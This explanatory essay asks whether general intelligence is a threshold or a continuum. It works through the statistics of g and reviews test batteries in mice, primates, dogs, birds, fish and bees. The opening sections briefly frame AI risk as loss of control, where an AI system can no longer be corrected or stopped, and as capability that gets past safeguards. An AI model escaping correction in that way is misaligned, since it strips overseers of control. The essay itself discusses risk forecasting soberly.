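# Is general intelligence a threshold or a continuum, and what that means for AI risk

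## What "general" and "threshold" can mean

General intelligence is the capacity of a mind or machine to deal with many kinds of problem, whereas a specialised ability deals with one. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people for more than a century, biologists look for it in other animals, and AI researchers have wanted to build it since the early years of their field. They disagree about what sort of property it is. Some think a mind either has it or lacks it, so there is a threshold somewhere between mice and humans, or between one AI model and its successor. Others think it comes in degrees. A third group considers the phrase a convenient name for many separate skills with no common core.

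The disagreement matters for AI risk, the possibility that AI systems cause large-scale harm, because it affects how much warning people would get. Suppose the gravest danger is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, and only a generally intelligent system could cause it. If general intelligence arrives at a threshold, the last system below it might pass every safety test, and developers could learn little from its results about the next one. On a continuum, weaker systems should show weaker forms of the same trouble first, and developers and governments could learn from them.

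Gradual progress doesn't guarantee enough warning, because a quantity can rise without any jump and still rise faster than a government can respond. Some thresholds are also visible well in advance to anyone who measures the right thing. How much warning to expect therefore depends on what "general" means and on the kind of threshold.

### Three senses of general intelligence

The most familiar sense of "general" is broad performance, or doing well at many tasks. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) quotes a classic formula for it, "the capacity of getting along well in all sorts of situations", and argues that this conflates capability with generality. Capability is how difficult a task a system can solve, and generality is how evenly that capability extends over different kinds of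 task. A savant has high capability and low generality, while an assistant that could handle a very wide range of simple errands, but nothing harder, would have the reverse. A capability profile would describe either more fully, because it lists levels on separate abilities, a detail lost in a single overall score.

Much of the debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI) uses this sense. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes two proposals. Hendrycks and colleagues would reserve the term for an AI at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult, while Morris and colleagues grade systems by their depth on particular tasks and their breadth across tasks. The educated adult is a mark that people have chosen on a scale, as a school chooses a pass mark, so a system can cross it without anything unusual happening internally.

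Psychologists often use "general intelligence" differently, to mean a common factor, which is a single statistical dimension that summarises the correlations among many tests. When all the individuals tested belong to one species, this factor is called *g*. It describes a pattern in the differences between individuals.

"General" can also refer to the ability to learn new tasks. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call this the "potential" view and note that testing it requires controlled learning situations, because a test of existing skills doesn't show how the test-taker acquired them. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) adopts a definition of human intelligence from the psychologist Linda Gottfredson that leans toward this view. It includes learning quickly and learning from experience, as well as reasoning, planning and abstract thought. The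 best-known advocate of this sense in the AI debate is François Chollet. According to Krakauer, Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for AI models) measure skill, and that a developer can produce skill with enough training data.

Something can easily be general in one of these senses but not in another. A phrase book covers many situations but cannot learn. A newborn child will learn almost anything, despite being able to do almost nothing at first. If all the pupils in a class earned the same high marks in every subject, their performance would be broad but would show no common factor, because subjects can only be correlated when pupils' marks differ.

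### The positive manifold and the first principal component

The statistical sense of "general" began with Charles Spearman's *General Intelligence* (1904), which compared boys at an English preparatory school on six measures: classics, French, English, mathematics, musical talent, and the ability to tell apart two nearly identical tones. All fifteen correlations between pairs of measures were positive, ranging from 0.40 (music and tone discrimination) to 0.83 (classics and French). (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other.) Even tone discrimination, which seems unrelated to Latin, correlated with classics at 0.66. Spearman concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", which left open whether there was one function or several.

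Psychologists use the term "positive manifold" for this pattern, in which scores on different tests all correlate positively across individuals. Burkart and colleagues count it among the most replicated findings in the study of human differences. Spearman used his own formulas, but researchers today often summarise the pattern by extracting the first principal component of the scores.

The procedure first puts every test on the same scale by subtracting its average score and dividing by its standard deviation. Each test then has a variance of 1, so the total variance of *k* tests is *k*. Each individual becomes a point in a space with one axis per test. If the tests correlate, the cloud of points has a longest direction, which is the first principal component. Algebraically, this component is the weighted sum of test scores that varies most between individuals when the squared weights must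 add up to 1. The variance of this sum is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, and dividing it by *k* gives the share of total variance that the component accounts for. An individual's score on the component is the weighted sum of that individual's test scores. Factor analysis is similar, but it first sets aside the part of each score that is specific to one test.

A simple case shows what the share means. Let every pair of tests correlate at the same positive value *r*. No test then differs from any other in its relation to the rest, so all the weights are equal, and the component is proportional to the plain average of the scores. *A Geometric Perspective on the Power of Principal Component Association Tests* (2017), a statistical paper on studies that measure several traits at once, gives the first eigenvalue for this case as 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, and every other eigenvalue as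 1 − *r*. The share of variance in the first component is therefore

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

With four tests and *r* = 0.3, one can check this by hand. The variance of the sum of the four scores is 4 (one for each test) plus 12 × 0.3 (one for each ordered pair), or 7.6. Each weight is one half, so the variance of the weighted sum is a quarter of that, 1.9, which is 47.5% of the total variance of 4. Ten tests with the same correlations give 3.7 out of 10, or 37%.

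| Correlation between every pair | 2 tests | 4 tests | 10 tests | 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 47.5% | 37% | 30.7% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 70% | 64% | 60.4% |

Such percentages can mislead. In the top row, four uncorrelated tests still yield a "first component" with a quarter of the variance, because the four components share the variance equally and one of them has to be listed first. In a real sample the figure would be a little higher, because chance produces small correlations. As the number of tests grows, the first component's share falls towards *r*.

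The percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the number of tests. Burkart and colleagues put the usual share for *g* in people at around 40%, and Krakauer gives a range of 40–60%. If all correlations were equal, a share of 40% would imply a correlation of 0.2 in a battery of four tests and 0.33 in a battery of ten. Spearman's six measures, with an average correlation of 0.61, give about 68%, but they are few and similar, covering only school subjects and two musical tests.

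The existence of the factor follows mathematically from the positive manifold, so it is not a further discovery. The statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in *Factor Models in Statistics* (2015) that, by a theorem of linear algebra, if no two tests correlate negatively, anyone who fits a factor model can choose its leading factor so that every test is positively related to it. The empirical findings are how large the correlations are and how widely they hold. What produces them is a separate question, and a single shared ability is only one of the candidates.

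### A factor describes a population

Krakauer distinguishes two meanings of *g* that are easily confused. Psychometric *g* is a statistical regularity, which hardly anyone disputes. Psychological *g* would be a real capacity in each person's mind that causes the regularity, and many researchers dispute that it exists.

Correlations between people cannot settle the second claim, as Borsboom and colleagues explain in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (2009). They start with heritability, the share of the differences in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. If an epidemic killed everyone except one person, height would no longer have a heritability, because there would be no differences between people, but the survivor's body would be unchanged. The same holds for a common factor. The survivor could still solve equations and find the way home,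 but there would be no *g*, because there would be no differences between people to correlate.

Two variables can even be related one way across people and the opposite way within each person. In an invented example from the same chapter, coffee makes every individual more neurotic, yet people who drink a lot of it are on the whole less neurotic than people who drink little.

Borsboom and colleagues describe a 1997 simulation in which Molenaar, Huizenga and Nesselroade created artificial people whose scores varied over time. Each had a different inner structure, with one person's scores following a single factor, another's following two, and so on up to four. When the researchers compared the people with one another, as an ordinary study of intelligence does, one factor was enough to fit the differences between them. In a later simulation, Molenaar estimated each person's factor scores twice,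 once from the comparison between people and once from that person's own record over time. The two sets of scores correlated weakly, and in some cases negatively.

The simulations show that a clean single factor across people is no evidence against such radical internal differences between them, but they do not show that real people differ this way. To find out, a researcher would have to test the same individuals many times and examine how each one varies, which studies of *g* rarely do.

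A single AI model, tested once, has a capability profile but no *g*, because a common factor can appear only across many models. That factor also depends on which models and tests the researcher picks. This is one reason Hernández-Orallo and colleagues set out to define generality for a single system. It also means that the first component's share, however high, cannot show that a particular model has crossed a threshold.

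### Modules

Researchers usually contrast a general ability with a module, a mental mechanism specialised for one kind of problem and largely independent of the rest. The philosopher Jerry Fodor drew up the standard list of a module's features in 1983. As Burkart and colleagues summarise it, a module takes in information from only one domain, runs fast and automatically, delivers simple outputs, develops reliably without explicit learning, and has a fixed place in the brain. Most importantly, other mental processes cannot influence how it works. Optical illusions are the standard example, because someone who has measured two lines and knows they are equal still sees one as longer.

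Some animals also have narrow abilities. Birds that store food can have an excellent memory for places without being unusually clever in other ways. Some digging wasps measure a hole before they put a larva and its prey inside, but a wasp interrupted at any point in the sequence has to start again from the beginning. This suggests that it follows a fixed routine without understanding the task.

Modules and general intelligence can exist in the same mind. A module's output, such as the recognition of a face, can be used in reasoning. Practice can also produce skills that look like modules. A trained chess player or algebra student works quickly and without effort, but learned the skill slowly and by general means. Burkart and colleagues call these learned skills secondary modules and the evolved kind primary modules. They warn that an observer cannot distinguish the two by speed and ease alone.

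The dispute over modules is also partly about definitions. Some writers believe that the human mind consists entirely of modules, but several of them define "module" much more loosely than Fodor did, allowing for learning and central control. Under that definition, their view hardly conflicts with general intelligence.

A positive manifold does not rule out modules either, because minds made wholly of modules could produce one if whatever strengthens one module in an individual, such as good nutrition, tends to strengthen the others. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, accuse Burkart and colleagues of confusing the two levels, and describe general intelligence as "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". They are right that the correlations do not show how specialised the underlying mechanisms are. Other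 kinds of evidence are needed to determine whether *g* nevertheless reflects a real trait in some species.

### Four kinds of threshold

"Threshold" is at least as ambiguous as "general". It has four meanings, each with an everyday counterpart outside the study of minds or machines.

**A threshold in mechanism** is the appearance of a new kind of process. A small child may "read" thirty words by remembering their shapes. Then the child learns to sound out letters, a different process that works on words the child has never seen. The change need not improve results at once. For a few weeks, the child who sounds out letters may read more slowly than the one who memorises.

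**A threshold in performance** is a sudden rise in success on a task while the underlying ability improves smoothly. A high jumper who gains a centimetre a month fails at a bar of 1.50 metres for months and then clears it, despite improving no more in the last month than in any other. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues plot an agent's success rate against task difficulty. In the extreme case the curve is a step, with complete success up to some difficulty and complete failure beyond it. If such an agent slowly improves, it goes suddenly from always failing a given task to always succeeding at it.

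**A threshold in feedback** is the critical value of a rate above which a process sustains its own growth. In an epidemic, the rate is the average number of people each infected person infects, and the critical value is 1. If the rate is 0.9, 100 new cases shrink to about 35 after ten rounds of infection. If it is 1.1, they grow to about 259. A small change in the rate can therefore determine whether the disease dies out or spreads. The possible counterpart in AI is a system that helps build its own, better successor.

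**A threshold in consequences** is a sharp change in effects on the world when the system changes only a little. For example, a town behind a flood wall stays dry while the river rises a centimetre an hour, then floods once the water passes the top. The height of the wall sets the critical level, so even perfect measurements of the river would not be enough to predict the flood.

A continuum in one of these senses is compatible with a threshold in another. A toddler who grows by less than a centimetre a month can one morning reach the latch of the front door. The growth was continuous and involved no new mechanism, but the toddler went from never being able to open the door to always being able to, which is a threshold in performance. The toddler can now walk out into traffic, which is a threshold in consequences. The early reader shows the opposite combination, a new mechanism with no immediate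 jump in results. So someone who says intelligence is a continuum and someone who says it has a threshold may both be right, if one is talking about how an ability grows and the other about what it makes possible.

The senses of "threshold" differ most in which measurements would give warning. A coach who measures the height of each jump can forecast the month when a high jumper will clear the bar, but a coach who records only "cleared" or "failed" will be surprised. For an epidemic, the useful measurement is the rate of infection. The number of cases so far can mislead, because it may be small whether the rate is above or below the critical value. Predicting a flood requires the height of both the wall and the river. A threshold in mechanism is the hardest to foresee, since measurements of the old process may contain no trace of the new one. For example, one cannot tell from the number of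 words a child has memorised when the child will start to sound words out.

A steady rise in AI test scores from one model to the next is good evidence against a jump in performance on those tests. It doesn't show whether the newest model reached its score by a new kind of process, how close AI research is to sustaining its own growth, or how much more capability it would take to get past existing safeguards.

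## Do animals of one species vary in a single general ability?

If a threshold separates general minds from the rest, it could lie between humans and other animals. One way to look for it is to test whether the positive manifold that psychologists reliably find in people also appears in mice, dogs or magpies. Education could not explain a manifold in these animals. A common factor in many species would suggest that people inherited theirs from a shared ancestor, or that such a factor evolves easily. If animals varied only in unrelated skills, *g* might be unique to humans.

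### How a test battery works

Researchers give the same animals several tasks and score each animal on each one. Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task*, gave wild Western Australian magpies four tasks with mozzarella as the reward. In the associative learning task, a bird had to learn which of two shades of a colour marked the lid over the cheese, and its score was the number of trials it needed to choose correctly 10 times out of 12. In the spatial memory task, it had to remember over three days which of eight wells held the cheese. In the third task, it chose between boards with different numbers of cheese strands. In the fourth, the only social task, it watched a person hide cheese in one of eight wells and then searched for it.

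The researcher then correlates every pair of tasks and extracts the first principal component. A task's correlation with that component is its loading. *A Modular Mind?* (Amici, Barney and colleagues, 2012) explains that the same individuals should do better in every domain if there is a general factor, while different individuals should excel in different domains if skills are separate.

Many biologists accept a general factor if every task loads positively on the first component and that component accounts for more than 30% of the variance. Ashton, Thornton and colleagues (2022) state this rule of thumb in *Long-term repeatability of cognitive performance*. Many biologists also require an eigenvalue above 1.

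This standard is easy to meet with a small battery. The largest eigenvalue can't be below 1, and a three-task battery automatically passes the 30% rule because the first component always explains at least a third of the variance. With four tasks the guaranteed share is a quarter, so chance correlations need to raise it only slightly. The requirement for positive loadings is the only one a small battery can realistically fail, and unrelated tasks may still meet it by chance. Each additional task is as likely to load in the same direction as in the opposite one, so the odds are one in four with three tasks, one in eight with four, and about one in a thousand with eleven. A study therefore needs many tasks as well as many animals.

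### Mice and rats

In 2003 Matzel and colleagues gave 56 outbred mice five learning tasks, chosen to differ in the senses, movements and motives involved: fear conditioning, avoidance, path integration (keeping track of one's position from one's own movements), discrimination, and spatial navigation. Scores on all the tasks were positively correlated, and one factor accounted for 38% of the variance. In *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) report that later experiments with this battery gave 38–43%. According to Blackburn and colleagues' summary, a separate mouse study by Galsworthy and colleagues in 2005 gave 41%.

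Larger collections of results give lower figures for mice. *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability?* (Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf, 2023) combined samples totalling 1,144 mice and found a share of 27%. A meta-analysis of experiments since the early twentieth century found 32% in mice, from 28 results, and 55% in rats, from 11.

Not every mouse battery yields one factor. In 2003, Locurto and colleagues gave 60 mice six cognitive tests and also measured their stress and activity. They found four components. One mainly reflected stress, and each of the others drew on a different pair of cognitive tests. Some researchers also suspect that most tasks in mouse batteries depend on spatial cognition. If so, the factor in mice might be a broad ability to learn about places rather than general intelligence. Even so, researchers have found a positive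 manifold in more separate samples of mice than of any other species.

### Monkeys and chimpanzees

In *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (2009), Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues gave 11 tasks to 22 captive cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. In one task, the monkey had to reach around a transparent barrier to get a piece of cereal, and in another it had to grab a raisin swinging on a cable tie. Other tasks involved number, sounds, hidden food and a puzzle. Because the scores were too coarse for ordinary correlations, the researchers ranked the monkeys on each task and fitted a statistical model with one general factor.

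The loadings ranged from 0.25 to 0.54. Squaring them shows that the factor accounted for 6% to 29% of the variance in a task, and about 13% on average. The researchers stress that every loading was reliably above zero, but their model could not have produced a negative one, because it calculates a loading as the square root of a share of variance. In a more informative check, the monkeys' estimated general ability correctly predicted which of two monkeys would do better on a task in 64.5% of comparisons. Only 2.4% of 10,000 simulations with random scores did as well. This suggests a real but weak common factor. The researchers found no sign of narrower factors for groups of similar tasks, though they warn that noisy tests could have hidden them.

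Herndon and colleagues (1997) found a higher figure in rhesus monkeys, 48% across six tasks. But they were studying cognitive decline in aged monkeys, and ageing can lower many scores together.

Researchers disagree most sharply about chimpanzees. In 2010 Herrmann and colleagues compared 106 chimpanzees with 105 two-year-old children on 15 tasks about the physical and social world. A single factor could not account for the chimpanzees' results. Tasks about tracking and locating a reward formed one group, and tasks about quantity, causality and communication formed another. The children's results formed three groups: spatial, physical and social. In 2014 Hopkins and colleagues gave similar tests to 99 chimpanzees, reported a general factor, and concluded that chimpanzee intelligence is heritable.

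The two teams asked different questions. Herrmann and colleagues tested whether one factor was enough to explain all the correlations, whereas Hopkins and colleagues extracted the first component and studied it. The same data can fail the first test and still yield a general factor. Suppose that all 15 tasks correlate at 0.1, except that five spatial tasks correlate with one another at 0.3. One factor cannot explain the extra correlation among the spatial tasks, but every task still loads positively on the first component.

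*Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* (Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about dogs. Finding several factors doesn't rule out a common factor above them. Researchers usually rotate the factors so that each task belongs, as far as possible, to just one, and this can hide the common factor.

The size of the general factor in chimpanzees matters more than its existence. Woodley of Menie and colleagues list it at 19% of the variance. In a battery of about 15 tasks, that corresponds to an average correlation between tasks of only about 0.13, so much of the variation could reflect separate abilities. They also point out that three published analyses of the factor used the same 99 animals, so these do not count as three confirmations.

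### Dogs

Bognár and colleagues tested 129 pet dogs on seven cognitive tasks and retested many of them to check whether each score was stable. The final analysis used five measures, which formed two groups. The first, which the researchers called individual problem solving, included persistence with a food toy, success at getting food out of a box, and memory for hidden food. The second, learning, included two measures of how quickly a dog learned to earn a reward. Scores for the two groups correlated at 0.47, and a common factor across all five measures accounted for 30% of the variance, or 28% after adjusting for age.

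The researchers then compared three models on data from the second test session of 72 dogs. One model had only a common factor, one had two unrelated abilities, and the third had two abilities with a common factor above them. The third fitted best, but only narrowly. With only two abilities, a common factor above them means little more than that they correlate. The researchers report two scores that penalise a model for complexity. On the stricter one, the Bayesian information criterion (where lower is better), the model with unrelated abilities scored about 47 and the third model about 49 once the researchers had removed the effect of age.

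### Birds

Flaim and Blaisdell tested 22 pigeons, aged 1 to 18 years, on four tasks. The birds learned to match pictures of animals with pictures of food, adapted when the rewarded colour switched, remembered a colour for a few seconds, and, in a reaction-time task, pecked at a target as soon as it lit up. An analysis of all four tasks produced two components, which explained 36% and 32% of the variance. Without the reaction-time task, every measure loaded positively on a first component that explained 44–45% of the variance.

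The researchers left that task out because they could not separate the time a pigeon took to decide from the time it took to move, but their conclusion depends on excluding it. Two of the four remaining measures came from the same memory task, which makes a shared component more likely, and the picture-matching task loaded on that component at only 0.16–0.25. None of the correlations between tasks was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

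Magpies once looked like the clearest case among birds, but it now seems that their general factor was large partly because of the choice of tasks. In 2018 Ashton and colleagues reported that a first component explained 64.6% of the variance across four tasks: associative learning, reversal learning (adapting when the rewarded option changes), spatial memory and inhibitory control. Blackburn and colleagues later used a battery that included a social task, which 36 birds completed, and the first component explained only 41%. The three physical tasks loaded on it at 0.63–0.79, while the social task loaded at 0.29 and dominated a second component. One social task can't establish that magpies have a separate social intelligence, especially as the birds were watching a human rather than another magpie.

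In *Extragroup interactions are not related to cognitive performance in a group-living passerine*, Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2026) analysed the three physical tasks on their own and obtained 55%. This does not independently confirm the 2024 result, because the researchers used that result to group the tasks. The scores in the two papers also have the same ranges and nearly the same averages, so they probably come largely from the same birds. Part of the rise from 41% to 55% is arithmetic, because the minimum possible percentage is higher when there are fewer tasks.

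*General cognitive performance declines with female age* (2022) reports that in 38 wild pied babblers, a social bird of southern Africa, the first component of scores on three tasks accounted for 59.5% of the variance. Most of this came from a correlation of 0.65 between two similar tasks, associative learning and reversal learning. Neither correlated significantly with inhibitory control (0.14 and 0.29).

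Pheasants did not show the pattern. *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits* reports correlations from −0.17 to 0.24 among four abilities. The first component explained 35% of the variance, but one of the four tasks loaded on it in the opposite direction from the rest. Tests of song sparrows have also yielded two factors instead of one.

### The average correlation across species

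Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, averaged the correlations between pairs of cognitive measures instead of using components. Across 555 correlations, the mean was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). They concluded that support for general intelligence in animals is relatively weak.

That verdict is consistent with the many papers that report a general factor explaining around 40% of the variance in animals, the share usually reported for people. If every pair among four tasks correlates at 0.185, the first component explains (1 + 3 × 0.185) / 4 of the variance, or 39%. Human test batteries are often much longer, and with ten tests the same correlation would give only 27%.

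The table adjusts for the number of tasks in several batteries. In one of them, Prentice and colleagues tested 80 Trinidadian guppies on three learning tasks. The last column gives the highest average correlation that fits the first component's share.

| Species and year | Animals | Tasks or measures | Share of first component | Share if tasks were unrelated | Average correlation, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
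| Mice, 2003 | 56 | 5 | 38% | 20% | 0.23 |
| Chimpanzees, 2014 | 99 | about 15 | 19% | 7% | 0.13 |
| Magpies, 2018 | 46 | 4 | 65% | 25% | 0.53 |
| Magpies, 2024 | 36 | 4 | 41% | 25% | 0.22 |
| Pigeons, 2024 (no reaction time) | 22 | 4 | 44–45% | 25% | 0.26 |
| Pied babblers, 2022 | 38 | 3 | 60% | 33% | 0.39 |
| Guppies, 2022 | 80 | 3 | 57% | 33% | 0.36 |

Poirier and colleagues also argue that principal component analysis and similar techniques can produce spurious results and obscure the causes of variation when researchers apply them incorrectly. Once a researcher has replaced five scores with one, nobody can see which abilities were correlated.

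As an alternative, they recommend mixed models, which estimate the variation in each task and the correlation between each pair of tasks at the same time. These models can account for repeated tests of the same animal and, if the researcher knows how the animals are related, estimate how much the same genes influence two abilities. In a case study with data on relatedness, Poirier and colleagues found genetic associations between abilities that they would otherwise have missed.

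The pheasant study used this approach and found that inhibitory control and learning about places had an observed correlation of only 0.09 but an estimated genetic correlation of 0.69. The standard error of the genetic estimate was 0.53, so the true genetic correlation could be close to zero. Separating genetic from other influences takes far more animals than most studies using test batteries include.

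### Noisy tests and small samples

A low correlation does not prove that two abilities are unrelated, because the tests may measure them badly. As *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* (2025) points out, researchers can only infer cognition from behaviour, which also depends on motivation, emotion and chance.

*The repeatability of cognitive performance* (Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues, 2018) combines 44 studies of 25 species to measure how consistent individual animals' scores are. It covers animals that took the same task twice and animals that took different tasks meant to measure the same ability. Average repeatability was between 0.15 and 0.28, on a scale where 1 means that all the variation in scores comes from stable differences between individuals. So most of the variation in a typical test came from something other than lasting differences in ability.

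The pigeons learned that one of two colours brought food, and then the researchers switched the rewarded colour five times. Scores on the third, fourth and fifth switches correlated at about 0.6 to 0.74. Scores on the first two switches had almost no relation to the later ones, although the birds, the colours and the procedure were the same, so a researcher who had stopped after two switches would have measured something else. In *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, Van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2019) similarly found mostly weak correlations between pheasants' scores on colour tasks that were nearly identical in design.

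Combining tests cancels out some of the noise. When Ashton, Thornton and colleagues retested magpies after three years, scores for spatial memory and inhibitory control were not significantly repeatable, but the score on the first component was. This is some evidence for the general factor in magpies, since chance alone would not have produced a lasting difference between birds.

Many batteries have also used fewer than 20 animals, which is too few to estimate correlations precisely. If the true correlation between two tasks is 0.185, the correlation measured in a sample of 20 animals will usually fall between about −0.28 and 0.58. Researchers could therefore easily find a strong general factor or none at all in the same species.

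### Is a general factor a law of nature?

Some researchers believe that a general factor is nearly universal among animals with organised nervous systems. In 2007 the psychologist Christopher Chabris proposed a "Law of General Intelligence", which holds that cognitive measures tend to correlate positively across individuals, and that a diverse battery of tests given to a diverse sample will yield a substantial first factor. Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2024) defend this law in *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)*, citing general factors in mammals, birds, fish and now honeybees.

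Their group answers Poirier and colleagues with a standard correction for measurement error, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities (the share of variation in each that is not error). If both reliabilities were 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.185 would correspond to a true one of 0.37. The argument is sound in principle, but the result depends heavily on reliabilities that researchers rarely know. If both were 0.28, the upper figure from Cauchoix and colleagues, the true correlation would be 0.66, which would indicate a strong general factor. The lower figure, 0.15, gives 1.23, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

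Woodley of Menie and colleagues therefore prefer to compare the share of variance that the first factor explains. This measure has the same difficulty, because researchers calculate it from the same noisy correlations, and it also depends on the number of tasks.

The main test case is the cleaner fish, a small reef fish. Aellen and colleagues (2022) analysed how 69 wild-caught females performed on three tasks: adapting when the rewarded option changed, detouring around an obstacle, and choosing between quantities. The three components explained almost equal shares of the variance (38.5%, 32.8% and 28.7%), and the quantity task loaded negatively on the first. The average correlation between tasks was close to zero. They suggested that small brains may lack room for structures that coordinate separate abilities.

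Woodley of Menie and colleagues reanalysed the data by giving every task equal weight. They averaged each fish's ranks and correlated each task with that average. All the loadings were then positive, and the resulting factor accounted for 29.9% of the variance. With a fourth task added, which tested whether a fish would eat a less preferred food first, the factor accounted for 19.3%. This last figure did not differ significantly from the average for 12 other species.

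The reanalysis does not show that the fish have a general factor. Each task is part of the average, so it tends to correlate positively with the average even if the tasks have nothing in common. Three unrelated tasks would each correlate with their average at 0.58, and the "factor" would account for 33% of the variance. Four unrelated tasks would give 25%. The fish fall below both percentages, so their scores on different tasks correlated slightly negatively on average. Woodley of Menie and colleagues urge caution because the factor had less variance than a single task. Their better argument is that the fish all scored about the same on the number task. If so, the experiment had little chance of detecting a correlation between that task and the others.

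The honeybee result is more striking but rests on little data. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues reanalysed experiments by Finke and colleagues in which bees learned to associate a colour or a smell with sugar. The bees then adapted when the rewarded option switched, and finally learned to respond to two stimuli separately but not together. One factor accounted for 46.8% of the variance among the roughly 29 bees tested with colours and 52.3% among the roughly 21 tested with smells. Correlations this strong would be unlikely to arise by chance.

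With three tasks, however, one factor can nearly always reproduce the correlations, so the data could hardly have supported two factors. In the sample tested with smells, simple associative learning loaded on the factor at 0.997, so the "general" factor was almost identical to the score on that one task. The reanalysis acknowledges that motivation or motor skill might explain the result and calls independent replication crucial.

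A positive average correlation is probably common, since the confidence interval in the meta-analysis excludes zero. But the law also predicts a substantial factor from *diverse* tasks, and few animal test batteries are diverse. When researchers added a social task for magpies or a reaction-time task for pigeons, the single factor weakened or split. Until such tests are routine, a factor based on a few learning tasks is poor evidence for an ability that extends to everything an animal does.

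### How good the evidence is, species by species

Many samples from several laboratories provide good evidence for a common factor in learning in mice. Rats probably have one too, although fewer results are available. In both species, the tasks tested are too similar to one another to show that the factor extends far beyond learning.

The evidence for a general ability is suggestive in dogs, chimpanzees and tamarins. The dog study had stable measures and a fair number of animals, but it could barely distinguish a common factor from two separate abilities. The chimpanzee test battery was broad, but its factor was small and came from one sample, and explaining the results from another large sample took at least two factors. The tamarin study was also broad but had only 22 animals. In 2017, Burkart and colleagues considered the results for rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence,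 but added that researchers still had to validate that interpretation, especially in primates.

There is moderate evidence that magpies have a general factor across physical tasks, and some evidence that it does not extend to social ones. The evidence for guppies, pied babblers and honeybees is weak because researchers gave them only three tasks, too few to test for a general factor properly. In pigeons, the result depends on which tasks researchers include.

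There is no good evidence of a general factor in pheasants or cleaner fish, and the best analyses of both species suggest they don't have one. Noisy tests could still have hidden it, so neither species is a proven exception to the law.

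## Do species differ in general ability or in separate skills?

The common factors reported in mice and magpies describe differences between members of the same species. Researchers can also compare the averages of many species, and a common factor in those averages is a between-species factor (G). If such a factor exists, species that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others, so researchers could rank species, at least roughly, by general ability.

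A factor can exist at one level without existing at the other. In the two invented cases below, each pair of numbers is one animal's scores for memory and tool use.

| | Species A | Species B | Species C | Correlation within each species | Correlation between species averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | (1, 1) (1, 3) (3, 1) (3, 3) | (5, 5) (5, 7) (7, 5) (7, 7) | (9, 9) (9, 11) (11, 9) (11, 11) | 0 | 1 |
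| Case 2 | (1, 5) (2, 6) (3, 7) | (3, 3) (4, 4) (5, 5) | (5, 1) (6, 2) (7, 3) | 1 | −1 |

In case 1, an animal's memory score doesn't predict its tool use within each species, yet species C beats B at both tasks and B beats A. This could happen if species differ mainly in brain size while individuals differ mainly in what they have practised. In case 2, the animal with the best memory in each species is also its best tool user, but the species with the best memory is the worst with tools. For example, good health might help an animal at everything, while each species has evolved for a different way of life. So we couldn't learn from even a perfect study of individual chimpanzees whether chimpanzees do better than macaques across tasks.

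### Laboratory tests of primates

In *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006) pooled published experiments on 24 genera (groups of closely related species) of non-human primates to look for a between-species factor. They sorted 30 experimental procedures into nine paradigms, or kinds of problem, such as moving food around an obstacle, using a tool, and adapting when the rewarded object changes. In one memory experiment, the animals watched someone hide food in one container of each of eight pairs. Chimpanzees later chose the right container 87% of the time, and macaques 61%.

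The researchers ranked the genera within each procedure and fitted a model in which performance is the sum of three parts:

performance = general ability of the genus + its special aptitude for that paradigm + random error

The variance from special aptitudes was only about a seventh of the error variance, but it would be large if genera differed mainly in separate skills. No genus showed a reliable aptitude for any paradigm. General ability alone correctly predicted which of two genera ranked higher in 194 of 229 comparisons (84.7%), and including special aptitudes did not raise that number. Great apes did reliably better than every other group.

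*A Modular Mind?* mistakenly describes this result as a general factor that accounts for about 85% of the variance. Guessing alone would get half of such comparisons right. The researchers also tested the model on the same rankings they had fitted it to, which makes any model look more accurate than it is.

Deaner and colleagues argue that apes did not do well merely because the tests suited their eyes and hands. Macaques see about as well as apes but still did worse in most procedures. Many of the tasks only required an animal to uncover a food well, which nearly all the animals mastered in preliminary trials. The result also did not depend on a few gifted animals that took part in several experiments, because the model still predicted 88.6% of 166 comparisons when each animal counted only once. However, the study could not show whether the result extends to social skills, because none of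 the nine paradigms was social.

The data were also sparse. Of the 30 procedures, 22 compared only two or three genera, and most genera were tested on fewer than half of the paradigms. A special aptitude is hard to detect in a genus that was given so few kinds of test, so the evidence against special aptitudes is weaker than the evidence for a general one.

### Reports from the wild

Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, used field reports instead of tests. They searched more than 4,000 articles for reports of innovation, social learning, tool use and extractive foraging (getting at hidden or embedded food), and took reports of deception from an existing collection. Across 62 primate species, the first principal component of the five measures explained 65% of the variance. Correlations between the measures averaged 0.60, far above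 the 0.185 that Poirier and colleagues found between individuals. Some of that gap is expected, because a species' total combines reports on many animals and is less noisy than one animal's score.

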